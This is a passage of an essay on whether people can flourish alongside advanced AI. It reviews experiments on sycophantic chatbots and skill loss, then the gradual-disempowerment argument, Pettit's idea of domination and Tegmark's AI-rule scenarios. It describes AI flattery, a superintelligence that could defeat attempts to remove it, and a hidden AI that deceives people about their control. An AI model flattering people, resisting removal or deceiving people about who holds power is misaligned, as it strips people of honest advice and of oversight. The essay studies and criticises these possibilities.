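Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral version, with a second program removing any validating language. In a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's point of view, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for some of the effect in their experiments. If so, an AI that merely stopped flattering the lawyer might not help her much unless it also told her when she was being unfair to her sister.

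In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants given an AI talked to it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where easy agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Both groups preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the AI, but the flattering group's preference was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The flattering group was also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 points against 5.70). Each effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation. However, they spent just as much time with others, felt no less understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. Of the four outcomes the team had named in advance as the most important,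 only willingness to ask the AI showed a significant effect.

The small drop in satisfaction seems to come from comparing the AI with other people. People in the flattering group felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and the smaller the difference, the less satisfied they were.

Offering people a choice of AI didn't steer them away from flattery. When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to keep talking to the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful.

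### Working without the AI afterwards

Flattery is a fault in the advice. Correct help can also leave people worse off when they have to manage alone.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked Americans to solve fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that had the correct answer to each problem and would give it on request. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more to do alone. People who had had the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked unaided throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

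That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but kept those who copied the AI's answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they instead excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The figures were then 71 and 77 per cent, a six-point gap that is the better estimate, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after the help stopped.

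How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use it, and the few who ignored it solved 89 per cent. The assistant is unlikely to have helped people who didn't use it, so they were probably keener or better at maths to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

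These adults had less practice than the others and may have been annoyed to lose the assistant, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers, but they didn't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The risk is greater for school pupils because they are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised maths. These students did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse when they took an exam without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version designed to tutor the students did less harm.

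AI advice may similarly weaken people's judgment about what to believe. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a four-week study in which conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false stories. But when they judged new stories alone after each session, their accuracy fell by about 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next. Their accuracy before the AI's help also fell, but only by 3.5 points. The researchers attributed the steeper fall at least partly to short-term dependence on the AI or to mental fatigue, and fatigue would be much less worrying.

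Even experts may lose some skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they started using it. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

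### When practice with AI helps

AI can also make people better at working without it. In experiments by Lira and colleagues (2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters on their own than people who had practised without it. They had put in less effort while practising, yet the advantage lasted at least a day. Just reading a letter written by the AI also helped.

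De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial for the World Bank in Nigeria. Secondary-school students attended after-school English sessions for six weeks, in which they used a chatbot based on GPT-4 with a teacher's guidance. In a pen-and-paper test afterwards, they scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students who hadn't been offered the sessions. Some of that gain must come from the extra hours and the teacher, since the other students had neither.

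These results can be reconciled with the fraction experiments. A reader can copy the qualities that make a letter good, but the answer to a fraction problem shows almost nothing about how to solve the next one. The lawyer would likewise learn little from a bare recommendation to resign. She could learn more from an account of how the AI weighed her boredom against her pension, provided she could follow it.

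All this evidence bears only indirectly on her actual problem. The studies of skill measure performance well because they use tests with right answers, but those tests cover fractions and English, not how to live. The experiments on flattery concern personal decisions, but they rely on self-reports. None of the studies followed people for years to see whether they chose worse jobs or partners after relying on an AI. Together they are good evidence that an AI can weaken someone's judgment in a particular quarrel or performance on a particular task, but much weaker evidence that people's general ability to run their lives declines.

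### What better advice would change

Better AI could remove much of the distortion that Sharma and colleagues found. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and it also gave confident figures for things nobody could know. An honest superintelligence would do neither, and it could also write the lawyer's message to her sister in the lawyer's own voice, or recognize that she ought to write it herself. Anthropic says that flattery has already declined across generations of its models.

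The company also calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient", because users often defer to Claude without being pushed to. They ask what to do or whether they were wrong, and accept the answer. People would have more reason to do this with an adviser that was nearly always right. In Liu's second experiment, people working alone solved 77 per cent of the final problems, so an AI that was always right would add 23 percentage points whenever it was available. Having relied on an AI lowered scores by about six points once it was gone. On these rough figures, someone who cared only about right answers would do better to rely on the AI unless it was missing for more than about four problems in five.

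The sum leaves out that the harm from relying on the AI might grow over years, which a 15-minute experiment could not show. It also leaves out that the lawyer needs her own judgment even when the AI is present, because she has no answer key for questions of value.

The effect on friendships could also grow, even without flattery. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that an AI with a memory and access to someone's emails could make that person feel understood without agreeing with them.

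Better advice would also make the loss of judgment harder to detect with current methods. Sharma and colleagues looked for false beliefs and regret, which people who follow excellent advice would rarely show. To detect the loss, researchers would have to give long-term users an unfamiliar decision to make without the AI and ask them to explain their reasons. They could use this test to compare two groups who had received equally good advice for a year, one that always had to decide before seeing the advice and one that simply got the answer.

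## Whether people can flourish if humanity no longer governs itself

A country, like a person, can get out of the habit of making its own decisions. Suppose the lawyer is now 66. Nobody in her country is poor, few people are ill, and everyone has an excellent adviser. AI systems also draft the laws, set the taxes and run the courts. Elections continue, but the winners approve whatever the systems recommend because it is nearly always better than their own ideas. The systems then decide to merge her school with another. They explain why, and they are probably right. She disagrees, but cannot find anyone with the power to stop it.

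A hedonist would say that the lawyer is missing only whatever pleasure her annoyance takes away. Mill thought a great deal would be missing. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he discussed the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He replied that the despot would need "superhuman mental activity" to rule well, and that the people would become passive. Sitting on a jury makes a person weigh interests that aren't her own, and Mill expected people who never had such duties to care only about their private affairs. The lawyer could avoid this by running a choir or a charity, but she would never have to settle a dispute between people who both had a claim on public money.

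### Why institutions have depended on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a society could stop governing itself without anyone choosing that outcome. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in all three. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people fairly well at present because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and because the systems need people's work and cooperation. They suspect that the second reason matters more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

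Most people in rich countries can buy a cup of coffee because they earn wages, and cafés open because customers have wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national income, and workers' share of that income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Governments need people too. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator depends on police who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

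AI could end this dependence in several steps:

1. Firms that use AI outcompete firms that insist on human staff. Wages may rise at first, while people do the tasks that machines can't, and then collapse.
2. Governments collect most of their taxes from AI companies, so they have less reason to educate their citizens or keep them content.
3. AI takes over policing and defence. It doesn't refuse orders, and it can predict a protest and stop it before it starts.
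4. AI drafts and interprets the laws, which become too complicated for people to follow without its help.
5. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that no longer need workers, for instance, can spend their profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

Competition between countries could lead humanity to stop governing itself even if no AI seeks power. A finance minister who keeps AI out of her department may see a neighbouring country that uses it grow faster.

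Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the problem would move to the state, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, which they call "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence, as in the lawyer's country. Under "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford food or land because AI-run businesses outbid them.

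### How convincing the argument is

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit's scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a public backlash could interrupt that progress, which makes both scenarios less likely. But this doesn't help the lawyer, whose country already has superintelligent AI.

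The historical evidence is also mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources and can therefore ignore their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments less democratic. However, Norway still needs nurses, soldiers and civil servants, so we can't infer from its example whether democracy would survive if the state no longer needed people's work.

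A more basic objection is that people could own the AI systems and tell them what to do. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and that any review would probably rely on more AI. This answer is convincing for thousands of obedient systems that compete on behalf of different firms and states, but less so for a wise and benevolent superintelligence, which would foresee people gradually losing control and could warn everyone. To stop the competition, though, such an AI might have to take charge itself, and people would lose control anyway.

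Officials might also give up control without competitive pressure. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) summarises an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith about machines whose advice is reliably better than a person's own judgment. He worries about institutions that demand reasons only from people who depart from the machine's recommendation. An official who accepts a recommended school merger would sign a form, while one who rejects it would have to write ten pages. Each acceptance may be sound, but after a career of accepting recommendations, the official may no longer be able to judge a merger. The institution could ask for reasons in both cases, though officials could get the AI to write them.

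Two other law professors, Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, go further. According to *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026), they think the design of AI is fundamentally incompatible with institutions such as a free press and the rule of law, even when AI works as intended. This seems too sweeping, because an AI that translates council papers for people who couldn't otherwise read them brings more people into public life.

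Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions AI makes, limiting its influence and strengthening people's control. But they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees about the danger and says all the options he knows of seem horrible.

### Ball's "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, attacked this future in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. The text is on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* and in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

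Ball describes a consensus that people will hand their companies, and then their governments, to machines that run them better. In the happy version, the machines are kind and people become passengers in "a very nice car". Some who expect this think it would be good, while others dislike it but can't describe an alternative that would survive the arrival of superintelligence. Ball admits that describing one is hard. He rejects the usual reassurance that AI is just a tool without real understanding, because he doubts that this claim will hold up as AI improves.

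One of Ball's two reasons for keeping people in charge is that they built civilisation and discovered morality and law, so this inheritance is theirs to look after. But people often entrust an inheritance to a trustee, and Ball concedes that machines trained on nearly everything people wrote are heirs "in some sense".

His other, stronger reason is that he keeps his standing as a citizen even if his neighbour has better judgment, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. The philosopher David Estlund argued similarly in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being an expert doesn't make somebody the boss. A surgeon may know that you need an operation, but she still needs your consent. This shows that a superintelligence would have no right to take power merely because it was wiser, but not that people would be wrong to offer it power.

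Ball also considers the reply that people don't control the world now. He made a version of this point himself in an earlier piece, which the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes: "History does not unfold by show of hands". He now says that although nobody directs the world, human beings are collectively its leading actors. But this is much less than self-government, since human beings were also the leading actors in Stalin's Soviet Union, where most of them had no say.

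The measures he favours might not give them much say either. Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that he called for tighter rules on data, clearer limits on what AI systems may do, restricting some knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred incentives and agreements with companies, because heavy-handed regulation might drive development underground. The report is hostile and mixes his proposals with the critic's own inferences, so it may be unfair to him. If it is accurate, humans would remain in charge, but a small group of officials and executives would decide what everyone else, including the lawyer, could do with AI.

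Harvard Salient objects that Ball has no account of virtue and so can't explain why human rule is worth keeping. Wise citizens would certainly make a better republic than foolish ones. But people normally keep their right to vote however foolish they are, and Ball's point about the neighbour explains why.

### A kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains what the lawyer has lost. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. A slave with a kind master may do what she likes all day, but only because he allows it. Pettit says she isn't free, even though she is left alone, because she lives under domination. He later used the example of Torvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who indulges his wife Nora in nearly everything but could forbid any of it.

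An AI that ran the country and that nobody could dismiss looks very much like Torvald. Arguably, only an agent can dominate people, since bad weather restricts them without being their master. A superintelligence that pursued aims and made plans would count as an agent on Chai and Railton's account. If it were only a tool, the people who controlled it would be the masters.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer raise a harder objection. They think the danger in having a master depends on how likely he is to interfere, so one who almost certainly never will takes away very little freedom. A human master's mood may change, or he may die and be succeeded by a cruel son, but a superintelligence might be benevolent for ever. If people could be sure of that, most of the danger would disappear and only the inequality would remain. Pettit would still object to the inequality, because he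 thinks free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. The lawyer could hardly do that with an AI whose permission she needed for everything.

Being able to dismiss the AI wouldn't automatically make people free. If only one minister or company could switch it off, that minister or company would have power over everyone else. If the AI wrote all the news, voters would have to judge it by what it told them. And if hospitals couldn't work without it, voters would have the right to dismiss it but would depend on it too much to use that right freely.

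The lawyer Arthur Sidney sets a similar standard for control of present-day AI in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026). Some responsible person or body must have the relevant information, the authority to act and the technical means to intervene, and must keep them as systems and suppliers change. Sidney calls the gradual loss of practical authority "authority drift". A parliament could lose control this way without voting to give it up.

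Dismissal of the AI doesn't have to be instant. Pettit imagines that you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. He can then refuse you a drink tonight without being your master, because he is following your instructions. Similarly, a country could require two votes, held a year apart, before removing the AI, to avoid doing so in a panic.

But Pettit also thinks people's control must not depend on the goodwill of those who govern. A benevolent AI would presumably step down if people asked it to, just as Torvald might promise to let Nora do as she liked, but on Pettit's view people would need a way to remove the AI even if it refused. A superintelligence could probably defeat any method they devised, so people might lose some freedom as soon as it existed, even if it only gave advice. One could conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence,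 or that Pettit asks for more security than anyone can have.

### Comfort, apparent control and real control

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several futures with superintelligent AI. Three of them help distinguish between being comfortable, feeling in control, and actually being in control.

In Max Tegmark's *benevolent dictator* scenario, an AI runs the world and everybody knows it. People live well and can choose among very different ways of life, but the AI makes the basic rules and enforces them strictly. A *protector god* AI stays hidden, and many people doubt that it exists. It intervenes only when it can do so without spoiling people's sense that they run their own affairs, so it has to let some avoidable disasters happen. A *zookeeper* AI keeps some humans alive, much as we keep tigers in zoos, and these humans are miserable.

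In a survey, people would report feeling far more in control under the protector god than under the dictator. They would be partly wrong, since the AI could overrule them at any time. But they would also be partly right, because the lawyer and her neighbours really would decide whether to merge the schools, and they would live with the result. Mill should prefer this to the dictator because people would keep practising government, while Nozick might dislike it because they would be wrong about something so important. Pettit would consider both AIs masters. An AI could avoid the deception by publishing a short list of what it would prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered plagues, and leaving everything else to people.

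The lawyer's own country has elections but little real control, and nobody has hidden anything. To measure how much control was left, she could count how often the voters or the council got their way when they disagreed with the AI. If they never disagreed, she would learn little, because they might have thought the matter through and agreed, or they might have stopped trying.

### Whether better government would be worth it

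Many people would reply that an ordinary citizen never had much control to lose. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy after controlling for the views of the rich and of interest groups.

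That result is less bleak than it sounds. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the same questions. When they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more than half the time. Voters together can also throw out a government, which matters even if no single vote decides the election. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, largely because democratic leaders have to face elections and a free press.

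A benevolent AI would prevent famines even if it faced no elections, so Sen's argument gives people little reason to keep the vote under such an AI. They would still want it as insurance if they had any doubt about the AI's goodwill.

It is also unclear whether having a say makes people happier. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people were more satisfied with their lives in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy, and that foreigners, who couldn't vote, benefited less. David Dorn and colleagues (2008) later found no robust link.

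People might gain a great deal in return for this uncertain loss. Legal Theory Blog's *Yung on the End of Law* (2026) describes the hope for a "Rule of Machines", with easy access to justice, consistent reasoning and no human bias. A tenant whose landlord kept her deposit could get it back the same afternoon. Corey Rayburn Yung, whose paper the blog summarises, thinks the debate over such hopes continues much older disputes about how to limit human fallibility in applying the law. A citizen of a decent democracy has much more to lose from the trade than somebody living under a violent dictator, who has no say in government to give up.

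She should also compare rule by AI with an elected government that takes a superintelligence's advice. That government could cure the same diseases and run the same quick courts. Rule by AI would do better only where people rejected good advice or acted on it too late. That would matter enormously if two governments were about to start a nuclear war, but not much for a school merger. Handing control to AI is therefore easier to defend for a few dangers that could kill millions of people than for government as a whole.

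People would also have to agree to let an AI govern them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. A similar assembly could consider how much power to give an AI. Its members couldn't consent for people not yet born, so each generation would need a real chance to reverse the decision.

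That chance depends on whether anyone still knows how to govern. If 4 per cent of a country's experienced officials left each year and nobody trained replacements, 36 per cent would remain after 25 years. By then many voters would never have seen people run a tax office or a court. They might also judge the AI by standards it had taught them.

A country could protect its ability to govern itself by leaving some towns to run without AI, and by having the national government work without it for a month each year. Human engineers would need control of the AI's power supply and regular practice in cutting it off. People in the towns without AI would wait longer for a court date, and some of their schools would be poorly located. If voters found these drawbacks too great and ended the arrangement, they would get better government at once, but the next generation would find it much harder to take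 power back.
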